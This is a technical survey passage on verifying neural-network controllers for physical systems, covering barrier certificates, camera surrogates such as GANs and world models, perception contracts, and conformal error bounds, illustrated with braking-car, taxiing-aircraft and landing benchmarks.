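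Suppose training proposes h(x) = 1.5 − x² for the example. The verifier returns x = 1.2, an unsafe state where h should be negative but is 0.06. Retraining might then produce 1.4 − x², which passes. The proof depends only on this final check, so it holds even though the training program gives no guarantee. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) remarks that combining an imprecise learner with a formal verifier works surprisingly well on many problems.

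Li and colleagues report that the counterexample loop typically needs a specially designed starting point and may produce networks that are hard to verify. Their alternative, certified training, uses the verifier's bounds during training. The program divides the region into boxes and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the condition in each. If the bound is negative, the program adjusts the weights to raise it, and it splits boxes where this fails. On a planar quadrotor, which moves only in a vertical plane, this produced a model that took a fifth as long to verify as one from the counterexample loop.

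The final check can be expensive because it covers the controller, the plant and the certificate together. In continuous time, it also involves the slope of the certificate network multiplied by the plant's rate of change. A verifier can enclose such a product between linear functions. If p is at least a and q is at least b, then (p − a)(q − b) cannot be negative, and therefore

pq ≥ bp + aq − ab.

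*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) combines bounds of this sort with splitting and compares the method with dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic. For one barrier network with two layers of 64 nodes, the method took 1.7 seconds and dReal took 635. The method also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 nodes in 145 seconds, using 9,142 regions, while dReal ran out of time. Another problem, with only two layers of 64 nodes, took three million regions and 36 minutes, so something other than the network's size evidently made it hard.

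### Which systems have certificates

Certified systems still have few state variables. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to prove the Lyapunov conditions for a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, a system with three state variables. The region where the Lyapunov function V decreases is larger than the certified region, so the controller probably works from more starting states than the proof covers.

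A planar quadrotor has six state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) trains a Lyapunov function for one that can be up to 0.4 metres from its target horizontally and 0.3 metres vertically, with a tilt of up to 0.3 radians (17 degrees). The wind changes its horizontal acceleration by at most 0.003 m/s², which is very little for a real drone. The neural network verification competition also has a planar quadrotor benchmark, but according to Ladner and colleagues, it replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so a proof there applies to the approximation.

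For harder cases, some researchers use simulation instead of proof. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor under changing external disturbances, then tests the claimed region by simulating from a million random starting states. The paper calls this "strong empirical support", but it isn't a proof. A million points are also sparse in many dimensions. With six variables, a grid of a million points has only ten values per variable.

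### Systems with random disturbances

Disturbances such as wind gusts or slippery patches of road may have no firm upper limit, only a probability distribution. It is then usually impossible to prove that the system will never fail, so researchers bound the probability of failure instead. They use a function V, called a supermartingale, that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start. If the average can rise by up to c per step, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is at most that starting value plus cN.

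Suppose x starts at 0.5 and each step multiplies it by 0.9 and adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. With V = (x/1.2)², V starts at 0.174 and c is 0.0003, so the chance of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps is at most about 20%. This bound is valid but very loose. Using the eighth power instead of the square lowers the bound to less than 0.1% for the same system.

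The choice of function matters just as much in larger systems, which is one reason to train a neural network as the function. Vertovec and colleagues cite earlier work that used linear bounds to verify such functions for discrete-time stochastic systems. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) extends the idea from safety to stability by verifying regions from which the system settles at its target with at least a given probability.

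## Verifying a system that steers by camera images

The tools for neural controllers bound a controller's output over a whole cell of states, which works because the state is the controller's input. A controller that steers by camera receives an image instead, and no equation gives the image from the state. The verifier needs the set of images the camera could take from the states in the cell, and a perception surrogate has to supply it:

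image = surrogate(state, z)

Here z is a short list of numbers, called latents, that represent whatever else alters the image, such as lighting. The engineer connects the surrogate to the perception network and the controller, and the verifier treats all three as one network. For the braking car, that network has six inputs (distance, speed and four latents) instead of 1,024 pixels and a speed. The reachability methods for neural controllers then apply, but any proof covers only the images that the surrogate can produce.

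### Cameras built from geometry

For a simple scene, an engineer can write the surrogate by hand. In Santa Cruz and Shoukry's landing system, the runway appears as two straight lines in a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. In an ideal pinhole camera, a point's position in the image depends on its offset divided by its distance, and a ReLU network cannot compute this division exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image. This moves the division into the equations of motion, and the network only has to compute whether a line crosses any of the four edges of each pixel.

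Two segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, so the test comes down to comparing signs. Two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when

|a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0.

Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, so the engineer can model the whole camera as a ReLU network with weights set by hand. This network reproduces the pinhole image exactly but needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line. A 16-by-16-pixel image therefore needs 17,408 ReLUs per line, while the controller has only 256 ReLUs.

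The verifier took 76 seconds on average for each region of states it checked. At that rate, checking all 4,096 regions would take about three and a half days. The requirement was modest, since the aircraft only had to avoid one particular combination of position and pitch over 20 steps of a tenth of a second each. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that their camera model has no noise and that the method scales poorly with the number of pixels.

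*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) presents a method for scenes with several moving parts. One example is Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links. The image of the first link rotates with its joint angle, while the image of the second rotates with its own angle and also shifts with the end of the first. The method divides the image into such parts, bounds how each pixel of each part changes with the state, and then layers the parts. For colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the images for one set of states took 4 to 26 seconds, depending on the task. The reachable sets stayed useful for several steps. The method requires a scene that divides into separate objects with known motions, so it is better suited to simulators than to real street scenes.

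A more realistic option is to start from a three-dimensional reconstruction of a real place. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, work with Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as a large number of coloured, partly transparent blobs that a program can fit to photographs. The colour of a pixel is

Σᵢ Tᵢ aᵢ cᵢ,

where cᵢ is the colour of blob i, aᵢ is its opacity at that pixel, and Tᵢ is the product of (1 − aⱼ) over all blobs j in front of it. The method computes a darkest and a brightest possible value for every pixel over a whole range of camera positions and angles.

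The main difficulty is the front-to-back order of the blobs, which can change as the camera moves. If the verifier allows every possible order and merges the results, several blobs of different colours may all count as frontmost, and the upper bound for the pixel becomes white. Li and colleagues avoid sorting the blobs. For each pair, they use a variable that is 1 if the second blob is in front of the first and 0 otherwise, and they bound each blob's contribution separately. The method handled scenes with more than 750,000 blobs and ran 2 to 14 times faster than the only earlier method of this kind, which worked on triangle meshes and allowed the camera to move but not to turn. The new method produces sets of images, so a proof about a vehicle would still have to carry those sets through the perception network, the controller and the plant.

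### Learned image generators

When nobody can write down the geometry, a network can learn to produce the images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach for the taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not the Katz of *Reluplex*.) They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones.

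The aircraft is a Cessna 208B that taxis at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. Its state consists of the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. A perception network estimates both from a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, and the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ. The training data consisted of 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. Two latent variables represent what the state leaves out, mainly the position along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

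Most verifiers at the time required plain layers of ReLUs, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller surrogate network to replace the GAN's generator. They first trained it against a discriminator again, but it seemed to produce only views between the runway's dashes, so a proof using it would have covered only images without dashes. Training the surrogate to copy the original generator's output directly worked better. To compare the two surrogates, they used a verifier to find the image each could generate that was closest to each training image. This check can show that a surrogate omits images from the training data, but not that it omits conditions the data never contained, such as rain.

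The first verification runs also showed that the generator produced distorted images near the ends of the latent range. Katz and colleagues therefore narrowed the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which they report had little effect on how well the surrogate matched the training images. They then proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. From any starting position with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, it reaches a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

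Their method bounds the steering and the motion separately, then rounds each reachable set up to whole cells of a 128 by 128 grid. Cai and colleagues tightened the resulting bounds in two ways. They analysed the aircraft's motion together with the networks, which keeps track of how the steering depends on the state, and they joined two steps into one larger network so they rounded half as often. In their comparison, the set into which the aircraft settles covered 661 cells with the original method, 383 with the joint analysis of single steps and 240 with two steps at a time. The two-step analysis took 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 for the one-step analysis.

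*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a few latent variables and reconstructs the image from them. The method groups the latent variables of driving images by the action recorded with each image. A verifier then checks, for example, that the controller steers left on every image generated from the left-turn group. This check covers only the controller, not the car's motion, so it cannot show that the car stays on the road.

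### World models with and without latents

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that a GAN's latents are harmful in verification because they have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which values correspond to real conditions. Engineers therefore choose wide ranges, and the verifier has to consider images that the camera would never take. Their surrogate has no latents and produces exactly one image for each state. They tested it on a braking car and three standard control tasks. Compared with a GAN, it narrowed the verifier's bounds on how far the system was from violating its requirement by a factor of 1.9 to 69.

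Geng and colleagues also argue that the surrogate only has to be accurate where it affects the controller. They cover each part of an image in turn, measure how much the controller's action changes, and give the most influential pixels more weight in training. A second training term penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the real and generated images. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, this term reduced the average error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018, even though the error in the images rose slightly.

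The disadvantage is that the surrogate is fitted to the controller under test. Geng and colleagues note that if the second term has too much weight, the surrogate matches the controller rather than the camera. Akinwande and colleagues train theirs on images alone. They also object that a surrogate with one image per state leaves out the variation that makes camera-based systems hard to verify. For example, if the surrogate always shows the obstacle at noon, a proof won't cover how the system behaves at dusk.

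Their own surrogate also uses latents, but each has a physical meaning. In the colour version of the braking system, the only latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines the shapes in the image, and the latent can only rescale and shift whole colour channels, so changing the light cannot move the obstacle. The verifier bounds the resulting products above and below with linear functions, as it does for barrier certificates. The network has only 28,591 parameters, and training takes about 30 seconds on one GPU.

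Even a surrogate without latents leaves the verifier with loose bounds. Geng and colleagues found that the surrogate and controller networks caused, on average, 67% to 78% of the excess width of the computed sets over the true ones, and the equations of motion caused the rest. The networks' share grew with the size of the starting set, so splitting the set helps. Choosing a split from the current image alone can fail, because some variables affect only later images. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the cart's speed does not appear in the current image but determines where the cart will be in the next. Geng and colleagues therefore simulate both halves of each possible split and choose the split whose halves lead to the most different actions. With four state variables and a limit of 800 seconds, this method left 8.2% of the starting set undecided, compared with 21.9% when they halved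 every variable. On a braking car with four variables, 55.6% remained undecided.

### The braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues analysed the camera-based emergency braking system using greyscale images generated by a GAN. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, proved 2,669 of them safe, and found crashes in 3,463. They could not determine whether the remaining 3,868 were safe.

When they analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe. For example, a car about 60 metres from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 m/s stops within three steps even without braking. It moves at most 1.5 centimetres in the first step, but that can take it across the border into the next cell. The method then assumes that the car may be anywhere in that cell, at any speed up to 0.3 m/s, and so can cross the next border too. After enough repetitions, the car in the analysis reaches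 the obstacle. Joining two steps gave 384 proofs, and joining three gave the 2,669. Beyond three, the combined network became too large to analyse.

The controller was easier to verify when it acted less often, because the car moves further in each step and there are fewer roundings on the way to the obstacle. Reducing the rate from 20 times a second to 10 cut the share of open cells from 38.7% to 7.4%, though the number of cells with crashes rose by 1.7%. At 5 times a second, the share of open cells fell to 3.5%.

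Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell at the original rate, with the same GAN. They proved 6,536 cells safe and refuted 3,464. Of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left open, 3,867 were therefore safe and one was not. The procedure applies a sequence of analyses to each cell and stops when one of them settles it:

1. It simulates thousands of random starting states and latents. If one of them leads to a crash, a recalculation in higher precision has to confirm it.
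2. It bounds the possible images, actions and next states one step at a time, without rounding the sets up to grid cells.
3. It optimises the slopes of the linear bounds and splits the cell into up to 36 smaller ones, or 144 in three difficult cases.
4. It analyses several steps together as one network.
5. It takes the last set from the forward analysis and works backwards from the collision states to show that none of the states in that set can lead to a crash in the remaining time.

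The table shows how many cells each analysis settled, including those for the colour version.

| Analysis | Greyscale images from the GAN | Colour images from the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (refuted) | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward, step by step | 2,208 | 305 |
| Optimised bounds and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Several steps together | 3 | 0 |
| Backward from the collision states | 3,774 | 4,216 |
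| Still open | 0 | 1,825 |

Most of the progress came from backward analysis. The forward set becomes looser with every step, while backward analysis only has to cover the time that remains. Joining several steps, the main improvement in the earlier work, settled just three cells, and Akinwande and colleagues say they do not yet know why. The whole greyscale benchmark took 1,043 GPU-hours, of which less than 10 went to the 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already proved.

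### Crashes that no controller could prevent

More than a third of the cells are refuted, but this does not mean that the perception network fails that often. With the brake fully on, the car needs v²/15.86 metres to stop. The starting states that are closer to the obstacle than this cover an area of

30³ / (3 × 15.86) ≈ 567

on a plot of distance against speed, out of 60 × 30 = 1,800. About 31.5% of the starting region is therefore lost before the first image arrives.

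A single crash refutes a whole cell, so cells along the border of this area are refuted too. With the benchmark's steps of 0.05 seconds, about 3,310 cells contain at least one state from which even full braking cannot prevent a crash, and all of these must be among the 3,464 refuted cells. In only about 150 refuted cells would full braking from the start have prevented every crash. In those cells, the perception network may have overestimated the distance, or the controller may have braked too late on a correct estimate. Running the controller on the true distance from the same states would separate the two causes.

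The proved cells need a similar correction. The car slows down even with the brake off, so from about 39% of the starting region it stops in time without any braking. Perception and control determine the outcome only in the remaining 30%. Because the specification does not penalise unnecessary braking, a controller that ignored the camera and always braked fully would be safe in about 6,690 cells, slightly more than the actual system's 6,536.

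### Colour images and attention

Cai and colleagues also built a colour version, in which both the GAN and the perception network use attention, the operation that makes transformers hard to verify. With the controller acting 10 times a second, they proved 5,707 cells safe and left 7.8% unresolved after 3,609 hours of computing. They reported no result for a controller acting 20 times a second. When Akinwande and colleagues tried that version, the problem did not fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, a data-centre GPU.

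Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with their world model and the attention-based perception network with a convolutional one, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image. The procedure then settled 81.75% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours, proving 4,677 and refuting 3,498. Nearly all the rest were cells it had not yet reached. They estimate that the full benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, because the last fifth of the cells took by far the most computing time in the greyscale version.

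To see what attention costs, they gave three perception networks about 10 GPU-hours each, starting from the same block of 100 cells.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

The two small networks are equally accurate, but the convolutional one yielded more than twice as many proofs. The large attention network is more than twice as accurate as either, but yielded only a twelfth as many proofs as the convolutional one. An engineer who wants a proof today may have to accept a less accurate perception network. This is a poor trade if the extra accuracy would have prevented more crashes than the proof rules out.

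### How closely the surrogates match the camera

The only complete result uses the surrogate that reproduces camera images least faithfully. Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images with simulated camera images from the same states, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The greyscale GAN scored 0.449, and a world model for the same task scored 0.713. In colour, the scores were 0.489 and 0.823. The comparison may be unfair to the GANs, because their training images are not public and may come from different simulator settings. Still, the 6,536 proofs apply to a car that sees the GAN's images rather than the simulator's.

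Those proofs also cover only a tiny part of what the GAN can generate at each distance. Its four latents follow a standard normal distribution, but Cai and colleagues limited each to ±0.01 during verification, and Akinwande and colleagues kept that limit. A latent falls in this range about 0.8% of the time, and all four do about four times in a billion. The colour world model covers every height of the sun and lets it change from one image to the next, but it does not vary the weather or the obstacle's appearance.

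None of these results has been proved to hold for a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues write that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces", and their reference images come from a driving simulator. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world. Geng and colleagues suggest a statistical bound on how far the real system's path can deviate from the surrogate's, but leave it to future work. In their braking tests, which used recorded simulator images in place of the camera, the two paths differed by 4.45% of the state range on average.

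## Error budgets for perception and the statistical evidence for them

Engineers can also verify a camera-based system without including images in the proof. They first calculate how large a perception error the controller and plant can tolerate in each state. They then run the perception network on real or simulated images to gather evidence that its errors stay within that budget.

Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s, and its controller brakes fully when the estimated distance is 28 metres or less and otherwise leaves the brake off. In the benchmark's steps of 0.05 seconds, full braking from this speed takes 25.7 metres, slightly more than the 25.2 metres given by the continuous formula, because the car covers each step at the speed it had at the start. If the brake stays off for one more step, the car travels 1 metre and slows to 19.87 m/s, from which full braking takes another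 25.4 metres. If the obstacle is more than 26.4 metres away, the car can wait one more step and still stop in time, so any estimate is acceptable. Between 25.7 and 26.4 metres, the car must brake at once, which it does only if the estimate is 28 metres or less. The network may overestimate the distance by up to 2.3 metres at 25.7 metres, and by up to 1.6 metres at 26.4.

Underestimates only make the car brake earlier, so this requirement sets no limit on them. Repeating the calculation for every speed gives an error budget for each state. If the error in every estimate stays within its budget, the car can still stop after each step, so it never hits the obstacle.

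### Perception contracts

Researchers around Sayan Mitra at the University of Illinois call such a budget a perception contract. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that gives a set of permitted estimates M(s) for each state s. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: perception(camera(s, c)) lies in M(s) for all states s and conditions c in the chosen sets.
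- Correctness: the closed loop meets its requirement even if the estimate in each state s can be any value in M(s).

Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove. The approach is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof for one part of a system relies on an assumption about another part that engineers must establish separately. Here the proof for the controller and plant assumes conformance.

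In *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Hsieh (2023) gives two reasons to treat the camera and the network as one component. The network alone takes in an image, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible values, whereas the combined component takes in a state and returns a few numbers. The combined component also has a clear specification, because a car's distance from the centre of its lane is a definite number.

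The definition seems circular because conformance has to hold in every state the system can reach, and those states depend on its perception. Li and colleagues therefore start from a very rough over-approximation of the reachable states. They can then use a contract that holds on this larger set to prove a much stricter requirement.

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, construct a contract as follows:

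1. Divide the states into cells and collect images from each cell, with the true values known.
2. Run the network on these images and fit a linear function from the true values to the estimates. This function gives the centre of M(s), so it absorbs any constant bias, such as a network that always places the car 10 centimetres too far left.
3. Find the estimate closest to this centre that would make the controller violate the requirement from some state in the cell. M(s) contains everything closer to the centre than that.
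4. Verify the controller's code with M in place of the camera and network.
5. Run the network on new images from each cell and count how many estimates lie in M(s).

The third step uses no images, because an optimisation program can search the states and possible estimates directly. If no estimate leads to a violation, the budget in that cell is unlimited, as it is for the braking car when the obstacle is far away.

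### Lane keeping and landing

Hsieh applied the method to a simulated electric car that steers using LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in images of 512 by 256 pixels. The car must stay within 2 metres of the lane centre. The contract covers offsets of up to 1.2 metres and heading errors of up to 15 degrees, and this combined range is divided into as many as 160 cells. The images show roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. A verifier for C programs confirmed that the controller and the car's equations of motion meet the requirement if every estimate conforms to the contract.

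LaneNet's estimates often did not conform. In the finest division, more than 90% conformed in several cells, but almost none did near the centre of the lane. This happened because the proof required that the combined error in position and heading never grow, and a car that is already perfectly centred can meet that requirement only with a perfect estimate. When Hsieh required only that the combined error stay below a fixed limit, the problem at the centre disappeared, but cells near that limit still failed. A low conformance rate can therefore mean that the requirement is stricter than necessary for safety.

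Each score is an estimate from at least 300 images. With confidence 1 − β, the true conformance rate is at least

measured rate − √(ln(1/β) / 2N),

where N is the number of images. For 300 images and 90% confidence, the true rate may be up to 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. Hsieh warns against reading this rate as a probability that the car is safe, because the mix of states and lighting in the test images may differ from the mix on the road. The rate also applies to single images, whereas the proof needs every estimate in a run to conform. If each estimate conformed with 99% probability, independently of the others, all 238 estimates in a run of the braking car would conform only 9% of the time.

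Li and colleagues extended the method to find the conditions under which a system is safe. In their main example, an aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. It estimates its position and orientation from key points of the runway in the camera image. It has to stay within a series of shrinking boxes along its approach path. The brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun vary.

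Their algorithm learns a contract from sampled images and uses it to compute the reachable set. If part of this set leaves the boxes, the algorithm splits the starting states, discards the lighting conditions with the largest perception errors, and learns a new contract. If the whole set leaves the boxes at some time, it reports a counterexample. After 12 rounds, it found a contract that proves the approach is safe for one set of starting states. It discarded some lighting conditions with normal ambient light in which glare from the sun hid the runway's key points. It kept some darker conditions in which the sun made up for the weak ambient light.

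Li and colleagues aimed for a conformance rate of 90%. They needed about 34,500 samples to be 99.9% confident of measuring the rate to within one percentage point, and they used 40,000. The final contract covered 92.4% of the estimates. They then simulated 30 approaches under the permitted lighting, and the aircraft stayed within the boxes in all of them. It left the boxes eight times in 10 simulations under the discarded lighting.

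However, the proof assumes that every estimate conforms to the contract. The 30 successful approaches produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 98.6% conformed, so an average approach had about 14 that did not. One approach left the computed reachable set, though not the boxes. The simulations suggest that the system tolerates occasional violations of the contract, but the proof does not establish this.

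Engineers can also use a contract in reverse. Given an estimate, an inverse contract returns the set of states that could have produced it, and the controller can act on the most dangerous of them. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested this in simulation on adaptive cruise control in various kinds of weather. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios where perception errors had made the original system unsafe, and the corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average. They suggest the other 12 failed because the inverse contract, which they learned from data, did not always return a set that included the true state. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used an inverse contract to land a quadcopter on a pad. The same system failed to do this without the contract.

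### From confusion matrices to a probability of failure

A contract doesn't measure how safe the system is when some estimates violate it. To measure this, researchers model perception as a random process. They divide the states into a finite number of classes and run the network on test images from each class. A confusion matrix records how often the network gave each answer for each true class. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) divides these counts by the number of images in the class to estimate the probability of each answer. Suppose the network processes 100 images taken on the centre line, and it places the aircraft on the line in 90 and to the left of it in 10. In the model, an aircraft on the centre line then gets the estimate "left" with probability 0.1.

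The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the sum of the probabilities of all estimates y for which

plant(s, controller(y)) = s′.

The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Programs called probabilistic model checkers can compute the probability that such a chain ever reaches a failure state. The method doesn't need a model of the camera or access to the network's weights, so it works for networks of any size.

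Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) use this approach in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* to compute the probability that a system meets a requirement about the order of events, such as stopping before a crossing if a pedestrian is on it. They build a separate chain for each true state of the surroundings, such as a crossing with a pedestrian and one without. If the probability of each state is known, a weighted average gives the overall result.

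DeepDECS, which Calinescu and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses these models to design the controller. It divides the test images according to whether a verifier can confirm properties such as local robustness for the network's answer, and builds a separate confusion matrix for each group. It then searches for controllers that meet the safety requirements and offer the best trade-offs between goals such as speed and risk. The controller can act more cautiously when the verifier does not confirm an answer. Calinescu and colleagues used DeepDECS in simulation to design controllers for a mobile robot that must avoid collisions and for a system that keeps drivers attentive.

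A single confusion matrix combines results from all the conditions in the test data. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds a separate matrix for each condition. The paper studies TaxiNet, a network from Boeing that estimates an aircraft's offset from the centre line and its heading error. It divides offsets of up to 8 metres into five classes and heading errors of up to 35 degrees into three, and counts anything beyond those limits as a failure. TaxiNet classified the heading error correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

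For each scenario, which here means 20 steps in one kind of light, they compute a table A and a list b. For each starting state, A gives the probability of ending the scenario in each non-failure state, and b gives the probability of failing during the scenario. Two scenarios in a row have the table A₁A₂ and the failure probabilities b₁ + A₁b₂, where b₁ is the probability of failing in the first scenario and A₁b₂ is the probability of surviving the first and failing in the second. The results below are for an aircraft that has at least a 90% probability of starting in the central class for both offset and heading. The remaining probability may be on the most dangerous states.

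| Light in steps 1–20 | Light in steps 21–40 | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The figure from the combined matrix is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis in bright light and much too low for one that taxis in the dark. For a simulated model racing car that steers by laser scanner, the same method gave a highest probability of failure of 6.9% on a loop of four right turns and 33.8% on a loop of four left turns.

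When the order of the scenarios is unknown, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the starting probabilities that every scenario preserves. If every scenario that starts under this condition fails with probability at most ε, then the probability of a failure in k scenarios, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. They proved this with ε = 0.306 for any mix of bright and dark scenarios. The bound rises to 52% after two scenarios and 84% after five, so it soon becomes uninformative. With bright scenarios only, ε can be as low as 0.01 for suitable starting probabilities, and the bound is still below 10% after ten scenarios.

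Watson and colleagues advise taking the absolute figures "with a grain of salt", because the models are coarse. The calculation also treats the estimated probabilities as exact, although some of them come from few images. It further assumes that each estimate depends only on the current state and condition. Suppose a network misses the obstacle in 1% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in both of two given consecutive images is 1 in 10,000. If the misses come in runs of ten, the chance is about 1 in 110. Two consecutive misses when braking is due can cause a crash, so the model could underestimate this risk by a factor of about 90.

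### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Hashemi and Sasaki applied to segmentation networks, turns a set of past errors into a bound on the next one. It needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. An engineer collects N calibration scores, for example the errors in N distance estimates, and sorts them from smallest to largest. For an accepted risk α, the bound is the k-th smallest score, where

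k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

With 99 calibration errors and a risk of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest calibration error. When the new error is ranked with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It exceeds the bound only if it is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5%.

This argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. Errors are exchangeable when the images are drawn independently from the same source, but usually not when the images are consecutive frames from one drive, because a network that misreads one image is likely to misread the next.

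The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For a particular set of 99 errors, the true risk is typically between about 3% and 7%. More data narrows this range.

For the braking car, the bound has to hold throughout a run of up to 238 steps. One way to ensure this is to record many runs, compute a separate bound for each step, and divide the 5% risk equally among the steps. The probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the individual risks, so each step may have a risk α of 0.05/238, or about 0.02%. But k is a rank among N scores and cannot exceed N, so N must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 4,759 runs at this risk. Even then, the bound for each step is the largest error recorded at that step in any run.

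Alternatively, the engineer can score each run by its worst error. Errors within a run depend on each other, but whole runs are exchangeable if the engineer draws their starting states and conditions independently from the same source. At a risk of 5%, 19 runs are enough, and the bound is the largest error in any of them.

Such a bound can supply the evidence for an error budget. Suppose an engineer records 99 runs, scores each by its worst overestimate, and finds that the 95th smallest score is 1.4 metres. If the car's budget is at least 1.4 metres in every state, a new run has at least a 95% chance of staying within it throughout, in which case the car stops in time. That is far too low for a public road, since it allows a crash in one run out of 20. For a risk of one in a million per run, the engineer would need at least 999,999 runs.

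### An experiment with different bounds for different states

If each run is scored by its worst error and the network is accurate in most states but poor in a few, the poor states determine the bound everywhere. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the states into regions. It scores a run in each region by its worst error there, and divides the total risk among the regions. A reachability tool then computes where the system can go if every error stays within the bound for its region.

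They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from greyscale images of 400 by 600 pixels with added blur. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps each. They used 500 runs to choose the regions with a search program, 1,500 to compute the calibration scores, and the remaining 2,000 to test the result. The calibration runs had to be separate from the runs used to choose the regions, because scores that had influenced that choice would no longer be exchangeable with new ones.

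The target was for all errors in a run to stay within their bounds in at least 95% of runs. Across 12 versions of the method, the measured share ranged from 94.7% to 96.1%. With samples of this size, values slightly below 95% are expected even if the guarantee holds.

With seven regions, the reachable sets had a total width of 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method whose bounds vary with time instead of state. But the analysis took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the earlier method, because a reachable set that crosses the border between two regions must be analysed separately for each. With only two regions, the sets were wider than the earlier method's, at about 9.5 or more.

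Geng and colleagues describe the blur, which was absent from the network's training images, as a test under distribution shift, a change between the data a method was built on and the data it is later used on. Because the blur was present in both the calibration and test runs, the experiment does not show what happens to a conformal bound when conditions change after calibration.

### When the controller changes

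The controller determines which states the system visits, and therefore which images the network receives, so Geng and colleagues recorded all their runs with the controller they wanted to verify. If an engineer later changes the controller, the old runs and the new ones are no longer exchangeable.

A tight error bound can lead an engineer to change the controller in a way that makes the bound invalid. Suppose a cautious controller always stops the car at least 10 metres from the obstacle. In the calibration runs the network never overestimates the distance by more than half a metre, so the engineer reduces the safety margin to half a metre. The new controller brakes later and brings the car much closer to the obstacle. If the network overestimates the distance by 2.5 metres when the obstacle fills most of the image, the car brakes 2 metres too late and crashes. The bound was correct for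 the old controller, but the calibration runs contained no images taken this close to the obstacle.

A measured rate can depend heavily on which states are sampled. In Li and colleagues' landing experiments, the same contract covered 92.4% of estimates in the original sample and 98.6% in simulated approaches. For a racing drone, the figures were 72.4% and 93.6%. In both cases the system's own flights were easier than the original sample, but in other cases they could just as well be harder. Li and colleagues name distribution shift as a limitation of their method, since the measured conformance applies only if the states and conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples.

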